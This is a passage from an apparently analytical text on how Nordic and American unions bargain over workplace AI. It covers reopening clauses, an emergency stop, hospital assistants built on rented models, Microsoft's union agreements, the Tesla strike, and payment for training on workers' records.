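Fixed review dates can deal with drift because the reviews happen even if nobody changes the system. Every six months, the two sides could compare who worked nights with who did in the previous half-year. They would see that some nurses now worked almost no nights, and someone might connect this to the app.

By then those nurses could have lost six months of extra pay. The union also has little bargaining power at a review, since the system is already in daily use and the hospital loses nothing if the talks fail. The union would have more if the agreement expired on the review date and the hospital had to renew it to keep using the system. Employers would be reluctant to invest in a system on those terms. The union might hesitate to refuse renewal, because its own members would have to work without a proper roster in the meantime.

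A trial period gives the union this power at the start, when stopping is easy. Karolinska Institutet (2026), the Swedish medical university, recommends testing systems for algorithmic management, in which software directs or evaluates workers, on a small scale before wider use. It also advises employers to assess physical and psychosocial risks before, during and after introduction. The main aim of the test is to find and correct technical faults, but a union could also use it to learn how the system affects the working day, as the repair workers at Örebro did with their own way of planning.

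A trial on one ward is too small to show whether a model treats two groups differently, since an audit may need more than a thousand people. The supplier may also pay unusual attention to the trial ward. The results apply to the version tested, so without a reopening clause, a trial protects the staff only until the next update.

A log of changes helps the steward investigate a complaint. It would record each new version, feature and instruction, with the date, the person who approved it and the result of the reference test. Suppose Bjørn notices in April that he no longer gets any night shifts. The steward can see from the log that the supplier retrained the model on 3 March and that the hospital launched the app on 10 March, and can investigate both changes. A log kept by the supplier would probably have left out the app, so the hospital should keep the log and include changes made outside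 the model as well.

A log of a general assistant needs limits, because a complete one would contain everything employees typed. Management could use it to monitor them, much as it could have used the positioning data at Boliden. The parties could log versions, features and shared instructions, but not the conversations.

### An emergency stop

All these remedies leave the system running while the two sides argue, unless the clause says otherwise. In October 2026 Linder proposed a more drastic remedy in the Arbetsvärlden column *Ett nödstopp för AI skulle stärka svenska modellen* ("An emergency stop for AI would strengthen the Swedish model").

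He complained that the new round of collective bargaining was about real wages, working hours and competitiveness, with hardly a word about AI. He blamed the Swedish unions' traditional optimism about technology. Their discussions of AI sound sensible, he wrote, but seldom produce anything that can be negotiated. The optimism also rested on good unemployment insurance, which he thinks no longer gives enough protection.

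Linder had argued in his report seven months earlier that Sweden only needed to revive co-determination, without new laws or institutions. The two positions are compatible if unions and employers create the emergency stop by collective agreement.

Swedish law already contains a similar power. If work involves an immediate and serious danger to life or health, and the employer does not fix it immediately, the safety representative can order the work to stop until the Work Environment Authority decides. The representative is not liable for the employer's losses. Normally management decides and the union argues afterwards, but here the work stops first. Employers have asked the Authority more than 1,000 times to lift such stops, according to Aktuellt i Politiken's *Över 1 000 strider om skyddsombudsstopp* ("Over 1,000 disputes about safety representatives' stops"). Representatives clearly do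 use the power, though the number doesn't show how often they were right.

A safety representative might be able to stop a roster model that kept sending exhausted nurses to operate dangerous equipment. An unfair ranking would not immediately endanger anyone's life or health, so stopping a system for unfairness would need a different trigger. Suspected discrimination would be a poor trigger because the system would be off until it had been tested for bias. An inspector can examine a scaffold in an afternoon, but a bias test may require months of records.

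A breach of an agreed limit would be easier to prove. If a manager at Boliden used the positioning data to criticise someone's toilet breaks, the club could prove it without understanding the software. The stop could also apply to that use alone, leaving the rest of the system running. This matters even more for a general assistant, which people in the same firm may use for dozens of unrelated tasks.

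Stopping the roster model would work only if the ward could do without it. If the head nurse can still make rosters by hand, the ward can manage for a few weeks. If not, stopping the model could put patients at risk, and a conscientious steward would probably leave it on.

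## Bargaining with an employer who does not control the model

A clause that reopens the talks binds the hospital that signed it, but not the company that owns the model, which has no agreement with the union. An employer who rents a general-purpose model may accept every objection its union raises and still be unable to act on some of them. Whether the employer can act on an objection depends on which part of the system it concerns.

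### Four layers of a hospital assistant

Suppose a Norwegian hospital introduces an AI assistant that uses nurses' notes to draft discharge letters to the home-care service. A nurse corrects and signs each letter. The hospital buys the assistant from a Norwegian software firm, which rents the underlying model from an American supplier.

| Layer | What it contains | Who decides | What the local union can reach |
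|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The general-purpose model and its parameters | The American supplier | Nothing directly, though it can press the hospital to use another model |
| Adaptation | Instructions, sample letters and any extra training that fit the model to the hospital | The software firm, and the hospital where the contract allows it | Whatever the hospital may edit |
| Application | The program around the model, with its screens, logs, reports and links to patient records | The software firm builds it and the hospital chooses the settings | The settings |
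| Rules of use | Who must use the assistant, who checks it, what managers may do with the logs, and what happens to the time saved | The hospital | All of it, through ordinary bargaining |

After a month the nurses complain that the drafts never mention whether the patient has anyone at home. The hospital can probably fix this in an afternoon by adding a sentence to the assistant's instructions. The assistant also sends the head of department a weekly list of how long each nurse took to correct the drafts. The hospital can turn the list off if the program has a setting for it. Otherwise it has to ask the software firm, which may have many other customers who like the list.

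The model garbles notes in Northern Sámi, perhaps because its training data included little of the language. Neither the hospital nor the software firm can do much about that, so the nurses would have to write those notes themselves or the hospital would have to find another model.

The last complaint is about the time the assistant saves. If it saves each of eight nurses on a shift half an hour, that is four hours altogether. Management can let the nurses spend that time with patients or cut half a post from the shift. Liz Shuler, president of the American union confederation AFL-CIO, raised a similar concern in 2024, telling GeekWire that AI could increase the number of patients per nurse. Most nurses would probably care more about this than about anything in the drafts, and the American supplier has no part in management's decision.

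Rented models have probably not made local bargaining pointless, because the employer still decides on the application and the rules of use, where most of the harm and most of the choices lie. The union club at Boliden, for example, did not have to reach the developer of the positioning system to stop managers from commenting on toilet breaks.

But a flaw in the base model can pass through every layer above it. A rule that a nurse must check each draft works well against mistakes she can see, but badly if the model tends to describe women's pain in milder words than men's, because each letter would look reasonable by itself. The hospital could find the pattern with an audit and add an instruction against it, but in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, similar instructions stopped working once the setting became realistic.

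The boundaries between the layers can also move. If the American supplier began selling its own discharge assistant, the hospital might switch to it and no longer have the Norwegian firm to call. The supplier would then choose the settings for thousands of customers at once.

### What participation can reach

Susanne Bødker, who worked on UTOPIA, addressed this problem in a talk in March 2023. The organisers' summary, FES Future of Work's *Participatory Design & Workers Rights in the Age of Standardised Software* (2023), contrasts the Nordic conditions in which participatory design began (strong unions and fairly local control over technology) with workplaces that buy finished software from a few multinationals. It also raises the questions of which organisations could now be partners for designers and how they could gain real influence. Bødker's project at the Danish labour inspectorate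 offers a partial answer. Staff there learned to adapt a standard word processor, which helped because a word processor has parts that its users can change.

Bødker is also one of the many co-authors of *Participatory AI* (2025, revised December 2026), a more ambitious proposal, mostly from Aarhus University, to apply the principles of the Scandinavian projects to AI. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues concede that training the largest base models costs more than a billion dollars, a barrier that no community process can realistically overcome. They therefore concentrate on the systems that people build on top of such models. They raise but do not claim to settle the question of who should govern the models themselves.

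One of their five cases was at LEGO, where quality inspectors helped design a system that recognises a part under a camera and shows where to measure it. The inspectors rejected the augmented-reality glasses that the designers demonstrated, so the project built a display into the table instead. The workshops also revealed that many errors came from nearly symmetrical parts, and the researchers took this as their technical problem. But the researchers alone chose the AI methods, they struggled to get time with the workers, and no long-term evaluation followed.

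The inspectors seem to have lost little by leaving the methods to the researchers. The type of neural network probably made little difference to their working day, and nobody could have memorised thousands of similar parts anyway. But in a model that draws up rosters, the choice of training data largely determines who works nights. A union would have to work out which technical choices matter to its members before demanding a say in them.

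Other research suggests that participation usually stops well short of such choices. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, analysed 80 papers on participatory AI and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most projects consulted people on details but did not let them make the important decisions. The researchers running the projects often wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time or money. Some projects let other people, or even algorithms, stand in for those the system would affect.

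In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) had already warned about "participation-washing". Experts can hold a workshop for show and ignore what they hear. The Scandinavian critics of the 1970s feared much the same when they spoke of hostages. Participation can also be unpaid work, because users improve a product whenever they correct its mistakes. A nurse who corrects twenty draft letters a week does this work even if nobody invites her to a workshop. Sloane and colleagues think people should be able to refuse such work and should be compensated if they do it. The nurses' union can at least bargain with the hospital for paid time to correct the drafts, whoever owns the model.

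Elmqvist and colleagues want unions to bargain over how AI systems are designed, and cite the Scandinavian unions of the 1970s as a precedent. The precedent is weaker than they suggest, because most agreements of that decade left final design decisions to management. Still, the proposal is practical for the upper layers. The hospital and the union could negotiate the text of the assistant's instructions line by line, which most union stewards in the 1970s could not do with a program.

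On the base model, Elmqvist and colleagues cite two papers from 2024. Suresh and others describe a "participatory ceiling" that limits what communities can control, and suggest intermediate layers for particular fields. In health care, such a layer might consist of shared instructions, test letters and limits for every assistant that nurses use. Meg Young and others argue that participation could reach further if somebody invested in it, as companies have invested in spreading AI. A national nurses' union and the hospital employers could perhaps build a shared layer for health care, which would be beyond a single hospital club.

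### Terms in the purchase contract

The union has no contract with the software supplier, but the hospital does, and the hospital can write the union's demands into that contract. This is particularly important for promises that the hospital cannot keep alone. The reopening clause, for example, required the hospital to keep the earlier version of the system or work by hand until the talks ended. The hospital can keep the earlier version only while the supplier still offers it.

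Suppose a Swedish hospital hears on 1 March that the supplier will withdraw the current version of the model in 30 days, and calls the union to talks the same day. If the local talks fail, national talks may not begin until 6 April, six days after the old version is withdrawn. The nurses would have to write every letter themselves in the meantime, so there would be considerable pressure to accept the new version. A contract guaranteeing 90 days' notice would remove that pressure. But the software firm could promise this only if its own contract with the American supplier allowed it, and the union takes no part in the firm's negotiations with either the hospital or the supplier.

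Data protection law can give the union a chance to be consulted before the hospital signs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an employer that plans a high-risk use of personal data to assess the consequences and, "where appropriate", to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. Elmqvist and colleagues call the provision underused. This wording leaves much to the employer's judgement, but a data agreement could specify in advance that consulting the union is always appropriate.

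One hospital is a small customer, and a large supplier may refuse to change its standard terms. Sector or national bargaining could help by making every hospital ask for the same notice period and right to turn functions off. The signatories of Norway's AI agreement could draft such terms through their coordination group, though nothing in the agreement appears to oblige them to. Even then, Norway is a small market, and hospitals that insisted on the terms might have to accept a less capable product. A common Nordic or European demand would put more pressure on suppliers but would take longer to agree on.

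### Deals with Microsoft

Some unions have worked directly with AI suppliers. In December 2023 the AFL-CIO and Microsoft announced what they called the first partnership on AI between a labour organisation and a technology company. Microsoft (2023) said the partnership aimed to inform labour leaders and workers about AI, bring workers' views and expertise into its development, and shape public policy. The partners planned workshops through 2026 and a series of summits, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Labor Unions Team with Microsoft on AI Worker Rights* (2023).

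Reporters could not attend the two-day summit at Microsoft's headquarters in 2024. When GeekWire asked how workers' views would influence products, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, mentioned work with a teachers' union on automating tasks such as turning Word documents into PowerPoint presentations. Teachers may well have welcomed this, but probably no employer or supplier would have resisted it. Shuler said that the two sides had not yet disagreed and that they were just getting started.

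Two years later, the partnership had become mainly about training and policy. Shuler named these two areas in a June 2026 interview (Brady, *Can unions power the AI economy?*, 2026). Microsoft credits the partnership with shaping training programmes for American workers. When the company extended its cooperation with the construction unions in April 2026, it offered free courses and credentials (Axios, *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom*, 2026). The public accounts do not mention any product that Microsoft changed because unions objected to it.

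The unions did gain something outside the products, a promise from Microsoft to stay neutral if its own employees organised. GeekWire traces the company's friendlier approach to 2022, when it needed regulators to approve its purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. The AFL-CIO does not rely on goodwill alone, and its Tech Institute is a partner in the policy series that includes the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, which argues that workers need "countervailing power" as employers introduce AI.

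Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the Australian Council of Trade Unions in January 2026. It promises pilots in selected sectors and channels for workers to influence how the company designs AI systems. Microsoft calls it a statement of shared intent, and Dudley-Nicholson notes in *Unions reach deal with tech giant on AI and workers* that it is not legally binding.

The American Federation of Teachers, which has nearly 1.9 million members, got much firmer terms in September 2026. Its partner was the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training body the union had set up the year before in a $23 million partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is a binding agreement, and Microsoft was the first large AI developer to sign it. Microsoft may not train models on data from students or educators, except for narrow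 safety purposes. It must explain in plain language how its products generate their outputs, summarise the training data, and describe known limitations.

The agreement also covers the updates that worry the Boliden club. Microsoft may not activate a feature that collects new data, acts on its own or materially changes how the AI works unless it notifies the school and lets the school manage the settings. School administrators can then turn the feature off.

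Teachers do not enforce most of these protections themselves. According to Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet*, any American school can write them into its agreement with the company. A school district that does so can cancel the contract and seek damages if Microsoft breaks the rules (Fortune, 2026). The union's main sanction is to withdraw Microsoft's right to say it meets the standard.

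The standard excludes general-purpose products for office work, communication and "workplace assistance", even when schools use them. A similar agreement for hospitals might therefore cover the discharge assistant but not the general assistant that staff use for email. The standard's principles mostly concern data, safety and transparency, so a school could still use the time the tools save to give each teacher more pupils. Microsoft may also keep using de-identified data about how people use the tools to improve its products. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) cites research showing that AI models can often identify people in such data. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating.

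Even with these gaps, the teachers achieved far more than the AFL-CIO had. They could not strike against Microsoft, but schools could refuse to buy from it. More than 250 child-safety experts and groups had called that April for a moratorium on AI in schools, and New York City had banned most pupils from using AI tools for a year. Parents' concern for their children probably helped the union at least as much as its size did. Nurses might find similar allies in patients, but bank clerks or warehouse workers would have a harder time finding any.

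### The Tesla strike

Some companies refuse to sign a collective agreement, as the carmaker Tesla's Swedish subsidiary did. Tesla has 300 to 400 employees in Sweden and around 140,000 worldwide. The metalworkers' union IF Metall called its members out on strike on 27 October 2023. *After Tesla* (2026), an article in Nordic Labour Journal, says that around 40 people stopped work at ten of the company's eleven service centres. The Next Web's *Tesla ended Sweden's longest strike by buying out every last striker* puts the number at about 120. Roughly 80 strikers remained at the end, which fits the higher figure better unless others joined later.

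Other Swedish unions supported the strike by refusing to handle Tesla's deliveries and post, collect its waste, clean its premises or service its charging stations. Unions in Norway, Denmark and Finland soon joined them. Sweden's National Mediation Office tried for a long time to settle the dispute but gave up in the autumn of 2025 (Medlingsinstitutet, 2026).

In 2026 IF Metall stepped up its action with a tactic known as the yo-yo strike, in which the union reportedly sent mechanics back to work. Tesla took the opportunity to buy the strikers out one at a time, under agreements that kept the sums secret. Simon Petersson, the union's chief negotiator, defended the tactic in Dagens Arbete's *Simon Petersson om den kritiserade jojo-strejken* (2026), saying the union had known the risk but had to escalate.

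By August 2026 nobody was left on strike. IF Metall's industrial action against Tesla ended on 19 August, after 1,027 days, without a collective agreement. IndustriALL's *IF Metall Ends Industrial Action Against Tesla Today* (2026) had announced the end six days earlier. IF Metall's president, Marie Nilsson, called the outcome a failure and told Nordic Labour Journal that the union had let Tesla grow too big before confronting it.

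Social Europe attributes the defeat to the lack of a Swedish law compelling employers to sign collective agreements. The system relies on norms, which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was willing to break. Roughly 100 notices of industrial action achieved less than the secret payments. A multinational with few employees in a country can apparently outlast even a very strong union movement if it is willing to spend enough.

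A supplier of AI models would be even harder to strike against than Tesla, which employed the people who walked out. The American company behind the discharge assistant may have no employees at the hospital, so the nurses could withhold work only from their own employer and its patients. They also could not lawfully strike over the assistant while their collective agreement was in force.

However, the strike was about a collective agreement for mechanics, not software. It does not show whether a union could win a narrower demand, such as a longer notice period for new versions, which would be a small concession for a supplier. Nilsson also says that Tesla is an exception and can't really be compared with other companies. And Tesla's customers had no power to insist on an agreement the way American school districts can insist on the privacy standard. Social Europe recommends creating such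 power by making collective agreements a condition for public money in the green transition. A public hospital could apply the same idea when it buys AI, but it could only require terms that at least one capable supplier would accept.

A week after the strike ended, the Swedish Labour Court, Arbetsdomstolen, ruled in *AD 2026 nr 55* (2026) that Tesla's Swedish company had broken its legal duty to inform the union, under a section that applies to employers without any collective agreement. But the court also held that the company did not have to tell the union when it changed its supplier of car reconditioning services. A change of AI supplier can affect staff much more, so a court might rule differently, but a union without an agreement can't count on being told about it.

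### Running or building the software locally

Unions and employers can also try to depend less on the supplier. The developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so a hospital could run such a model on its own computers. The model would then stay the same until the hospital chose to replace it, and the reopening clause would be much easier to comply with. Experts working for the union could also search for particular biases inside the model and correct them, as Karvonen and Marks did for race and sex.

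The hospital would not control how the developer had trained the model. It would also need people to run the model, secure it and notice when it had become outdated, and many hospitals would pay a firm to do this. But the hospital could replace that firm without losing the model.

Elmqvist and colleagues imagine networks of locally controlled models that would consult larger ones when necessary. For example, a municipal school's model would send a question to the education ministry's. Their Danish school project has tried something similar on a small scale. Pupils marked the emotions in H.C. Andersen's fairy tales, and researchers used the markings from several classes to train models that the same classes then used. The pupils influenced the models themselves, which the LEGO inspectors never did. However, the project took a lot of the teachers' time, and its community of teachers has not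 grown beyond the pilot school.

Unions could also build their own tools again, as they tried to in UTOPIA, when software was expensive to write and the typographers had to make do with mock-ups of wood and cardboard. AI now writes much of the code, so a club could probably have a working prototype of a discharge assistant in days. The nurses could try it on invented patients and show the hospital what they wanted. Unions might do even better to build small tools for checking other people's systems, such as a program that runs the reference test every night.

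Such tools can be modest. Wikinsert, another of the cases in *Participatory AI*, is a browser extension that highlights sentences in Wikipedia where an editor might add a link. It makes no edits itself, so editors decide whether to add each link. In a preliminary study, five editors found that it saved them time searching.

Even with cheap code, for nurses to use their own assistant with real patients, somebody would have to connect it to the patient records, keep it secure, repair it for years and answer for its mistakes. The hospital would also have to agree to this. Unless the club ran an open-weight model, it would probably rent a base model from the same few suppliers.

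## When workers' skill becomes training data

The Scandinavian unions of the 1970s drew much of their strength from skills that employers needed and only workers had. The mechanics at Örebro could propose another way of planning because they knew how to repair a locomotive, and newspapers depended on typographers to make up their pages. If a model can learn such skills from records of the work, a union may lose this strength even if it has good agreements and the employer keeps them.

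### From interviews to recordings

Programmers in the 1980s built expert systems, which tried to copy experts' skill using hundreds or thousands of "if … then" rules drawn from interviews. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024) write in *The Economics of Generative AI* that these systems helped diagnose diseases and recommend loans but had limited commercial success. One likely reason is that experts cannot state everything they know, as the UTOPIA researchers found when they interviewed typographers. Economists call this unstated part tacit knowledge.

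The need for interviews gave workers some protection, since a mechanic at Örebro who kept quiet about a shortcut kept it out of ISA-KLAR.

A learned model can pick up workers' skill from records of their work, without anyone interviewing them. Suppose a software firm has 100 recorded chats with customers who cannot log in. In 80 of them, the support agent sends a link for a new password. In the other 20, all handled by the firm's best agents, the agent first asks whether the customer has changed email address. A model trained to predict the agent's next message would suggest the question about one time in five. If the supplier counts each chat by a top agent three times in training, the question appears in 60 of 140 chats, and the model would suggest it about 43 percent of the time. The best agents never have to explain why they ask the question, and may not have noticed that they ask it.

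The model can learn only from what the firm records. A chat log contains nearly everything a support agent does for a customer, while what a mechanic hears in a worn bearing isn't in any log. Management's choice of what to record therefore affects which skills the model can learn. A union could bargain over that choice, much as the club at Boliden bargained over position data.

### The customer-support study

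A firm that sells business software to small American companies introduced a tool of this kind in 2020 and 2021. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied its effect on 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines. The supplier built the tool on GPT-3, an early general-purpose model from OpenAI, and trained it further on the firm's own chats. The supplier labelled these chats by outcome, such as whether the agent had solved the problem, and gave more weight to chats by top performers. The tool suggested replies during each chat, which agents could ignore, and on average they followed 38 percent of them.

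Two trainers ran all the introductory sessions, so agents on the same team got the tool in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare how work changed for agents who had the tool and for those still waiting for it. Managers chose who went first, which could have distorted the comparison, but a check that allowed for this and a small randomised pilot also showed clear gains.

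Agents with the tool solved 15 percent more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth did not become significantly more productive and did slightly worse at solving problems and satisfying customers. New agents who had used the tool for two months performed as well as agents who had worked there for more than six months without it.

Three findings suggest that the tool spread the best agents' methods. Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. Agents who followed more of the suggestions gained more. And when technical faults shut the tool down, agents who had followed it closely still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, while agents who had mostly ignored it did not, which suggests that the first group had learned something. But faults were rare, so the estimates from these outages are rough. The study also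 didn't compare the tool with one trained without the top performers' chats, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-3's fluent English, which would have helped agents writing in a second language.

For beginners, then, the tool seems to have built skill as well as replacing it, at least over some months. The study can't show whether people who always work with such a tool become experts after several years. The effect on the best agents is more worrying. *Generative AI at Work* suggests that the tool may have distracted them or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt top performers' work.

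Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so they could not determine whose pay rose or fell. Managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20 to 40 percent of agents' take-home pay. If the targets stayed the same, beginners probably earned more. But suppose a top agent solves 3 problems an hour against a target of 2.8, and the firm raises the target by 15 percent, to 3.2, to match the rise in the average. The agent then loses the bonus because of a tool that learned from the agent's own chats.

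### Does the employer still need the expert?

A firm that can bring a new agent up to standard in two months loses less when an experienced one resigns. A strike would also do it less harm, since managers and new recruits could do more of the work with the assistant's help. This reduces the bargaining power of experienced workers, and of their union if it relied on them.

However, a model trained on last year's chats has little information about this year's product. The support tool made no suggestions on topics for which it had too little data, so somebody had to solve new problems first. The best agents followed its suggestions more often over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that the firm may then get fewer original solutions for training later versions. They saw no decline in the tool during the study, so this is a concern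 about the long run.

The need for fresh expert work gives an individual expert little power, because one person's contribution makes almost no difference among three million chats. A whole support team that withheld its chats could make a difference. In principle this favours unions, because they organise workers to act together.

But the firm may not need its own team's chats for long. GPT-3 was weak by today's standards, and a current model could probably answer many login questions from the product manual alone. The more a supplier's base model has already learned elsewhere, the less a firm will pay or concede for its employees' records. This is probably the greatest weakness of any union strategy based on training data.

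Union members may also disagree among themselves. Beginners gained most from the tool and could reasonably vote for it, while the experts gave up their advantage and got little in return. UTOPIA had the opposite problem, because its tools favoured the typographers over the typists.

### What a union can demand

Unions can ask for limits on the use of work records, for consent, for payment and for a ban on monitoring individuals. These demands affect each other. To give top performers' chats more weight, the supplier has to know who they are. If an agreement forbade individual scores, the model in the login example would suggest the useful question 20 percent of the time instead of 43 percent. The union would be asking the firm to accept a worse assistant, and the firm would want something in return.

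Individual consent gives workers limited protection. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, a guide to the American actors' union's 2023 contract, explains that producers can refuse to hire an actor who will not agree to a digital copy. An employee who needs the job may feel unable to refuse, and one person's refusal would hardly affect the model.

Existing privacy rules probably do not let a union limit training on workers' conversations with customers. The lawyer Vebjørn Søndersrød explains in *Sjefen kan sjekke hva du spør KI om* ("The boss can check what you ask AI about") (Kahrs, 2026) that a Norwegian employer may open an employee's personal work areas, including logs of questions to an AI assistant, only if the business needs to or there is reason to suspect serious misconduct. Conversations with customers are probably the firm's records and not part of a personal area, so the union would need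 an agreement to limit training on them.

### Scripts and performances in the United States

American screenwriters and actors both went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The studios thought it was too early to settle the matter and wanted to wait until 2026, according to Fortune (2023). The writers' contract did not stop studios from training AI on scripts they owned, but it preserved the writers' right to argue that such training exploited their work. The companies also agreed to meet the union at least twice a year.

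The actors did not win a ban on training either, but they got strong rules on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a particular performer's face or voice. In most cases a producer needs the performer's consent for each use and must describe that use in reasonable detail. A replica is easier to bargain over than a model because everyone can see whom it copies and which performance it replaces, whereas a model trained on thousands of films may draw a little on every actor in them.

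Both unions renewed their contracts in 2026, for four years instead of the usual three. WGA (2026), the writers' memorandum of agreement, requires a company to notify the union in writing if it sells a licence to train a commercial AI system on members' scripts. The union can then ask for talks, including about "remuneration, if any". The duty covers only licences to outside companies for systems that the public can use, so a studio can train its own model without giving this notice.

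The wording also ties the duty to granting a licence, so the union may not learn of the deal until the studio has signed it. Norwegian stewards had a better right in 1969, because management at least had to listen to them before its decision took effect. The American talks may also be confidential, which could prevent the union from telling its members what their scripts were worth.

Actors got a matching clause, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that more than 90 percent of voters approved the contract, though only about 19 percent of eligible members voted. The contract also forbids producers to use an actor's replica during a strike if the actor could have refused the work. This may be the most important new term for bargaining power, since it prevents an employer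 from using workers' own likenesses to outlast them in a strike.

Performers won stronger protections in advertising than in film. SAG-AFTRA announced that its 2025 contracts for commercials contained its first restrictions on training generative AI on performers' work. After that, it was hard for film studios to argue that such restrictions were impossible, but they agreed only to give notice and hold talks.

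### The Norwegian licence

Norwegian writers and publishers have been paid for the use of their work in AI training through Kopinor, an organisation that licenses copying on behalf of rights holders and distributes the money. On 19 December 2025 it signed an agreement with the National Library, which was training Norwegian language models for public use. More than twenty organisations backed Kopinor, including the journalists' union, NJ, and the newspaper employers' association, MBL. Kopinor's *Avtale om bruk av opphavsrettslig beskyttet materiale i trening av norske språkmodeller* contains the full terms.

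The library pays NOK 45 million a year, adjusted for inflation, to train models on the text of Norwegian newspapers. The licence excludes pictures, magazines and the most recent year of articles. The library also may not train specialised models that could deliver news services, which would compete with the newspapers. Rights holders can withdraw their work from future training, and the two sides meet regularly to discuss whether new technology calls for changes. If they cannot settle a dispute, either side can take it to arbitration.

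Much of this resembles Nordic collective bargaining. Organisations negotiate one price for everybody, and if the authorities approve Kopinor as representative, the licence also covers writers who belong to none of these organisations. Newspapers have some leverage if they withdraw together, because the library agreed only on the condition that the remaining text be representative. If enough of them left, the library could end the agreement or ask to renegotiate it, and the newspapers would have to weigh the lost income.

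The differences matter more for most employees. The library is a customer, not the journalists' employer, and MBL and NJ negotiated on the same side. They could ask for money because copyright law gives rights holders something to license. American studios own the scripts they pay for, and a support agent probably has no valuable copyright claim in a message about passwords. Kopinor's method therefore depends on a right that most workers lack, and their unions would have to win a substitute through bargaining.

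The licence also doesn't cover the base model, since it explicitly excludes any training done before the library started work on a model. Nygård-Hansen (2026) makes this point about the library's model, Borealis 2.0, in *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles* ("Norway paid for the text, but the base model is Google's"). Kopinor was paid for the training on Norwegian text but had no influence on the base model.

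Rights holders also cannot take their contribution back. They own no part of the models, and the models that the library has already trained and shared remain available after the licence ends. Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (October 2026) protested that the government was abruptly stopping the language-model project. The parties cannot normally end the licence before 2028, which would guarantee about NOK 90 million for 2026 and 2027. But either side may cancel at once if the essential conditions change, and the library might argue that they have. If it did cancel, the payments would stop while other people went on using the models.

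The licence money still had to be divided between newspapers and journalists. *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul* ("Historic AI agreement gives Norwegian journalists thousands before Christmas"; Greger, 2026) reports that MBL and NJ agreed in November 2026 to give writing journalists at the newspapers concerned up to about NOK 10,000 each before Christmas. A Nordic union and an employers' association thus agreed on payment for the use of employees' own work in AI training, but the agreement covers newspaper articles, not the chats, calls and notes that most employees leave behind.

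| Agreement | Work covered | What workers get | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US writers and actors, 2023 | Scripts and performances | Writers keep their legal claims; actors must consent to digital replicas | No ban on training and no payment for it |
| US writers and actors, 2026 | Scripts and performances | Notice and talks when a company sells a training licence | Studios' own models |
| Kopinor and the National Library, 2025 | Norwegian newspaper text | NOK 45 million a year to rights holders, who can withdraw from future training | Trained models outlast the licence |
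| MBL and NJ, 2026 | Journalists' newspaper work | Up to about NOK 10,000 each | Covers only writing journalists at certain newspapers |

### One support team, three clauses

Suppose a Norwegian software firm has 40 support agents, who each solve two problems an hour, or 80 altogether. It wants to train an assistant on their chats. If productivity rises by 15 percent, as in the American firm, 35 agents could do the same work. At a cost of NOK 700,000 per job, the firm could save NOK 3.5 million a year. The union considers three clauses:

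- **Ban.** The firm may not train any AI system on the chats.
- **Payment.** The firm may use the chats and pays each agent NOK 10,000 a year.
- **Shared control.** The firm may use the chats without names or individual scores, and the union must approve each round of training. For two years the firm may not dismiss anyone because of the assistant, and it may never use the assistant to replace strikers. If the agreement ends, the firm stops using every version trained on the chats.

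Under the **ban**, the firm rents a general assistant that is given only the manuals. If this raises productivity by 10 percent, the firm needs 37 agents, so the ban saves two of the five jobs at risk. Beginners get less help than they could have had, and the ban gives the union no say over the assistant the firm uses.

**Payment** costs the firm NOK 400,000 a year, about a ninth of what it saves. Every agent gets some money, but five may lose their jobs, and those five will probably stop receiving payments while the assistant keeps using what it learned from them. The union could ask for higher payments for the best agents, whose chats are worth more, but the firm would then have to rank everyone.

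With **shared control**, the firm has the same spare capacity but has to find other work for the five, perhaps handling difficult cases or training colleagues. The firm may accept this if it expects to grow. The union has to find people who can judge a training plan, and the firm has to put up with delays.

The clauses differ most when the firm launches a new product a year later. Under the ban, the agents' new solutions stay out of the assistant, so experienced agents are valuable again. Under the payment clause, the solutions go into the next version at no extra cost. Under shared control, the union can withhold its approval until the firm agrees on staffing beyond the two years.

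Shared control therefore suits a firm whose products change often. If its products hardly change, the firm may never need a second round of training, and the union might do better to ask for a large payment at the start, while the chats are still valuable. A ban makes most sense as a temporary measure, or where the records are too sensitive for anyone to use.

The firm could avoid all three clauses by sending its customer chats to a contractor and training the assistant on those chats. The American firm in the study already used outside companies for some of its customer support. The union would have to extend the clauses to all chats with the firm's customers, whoever employs the person answering.
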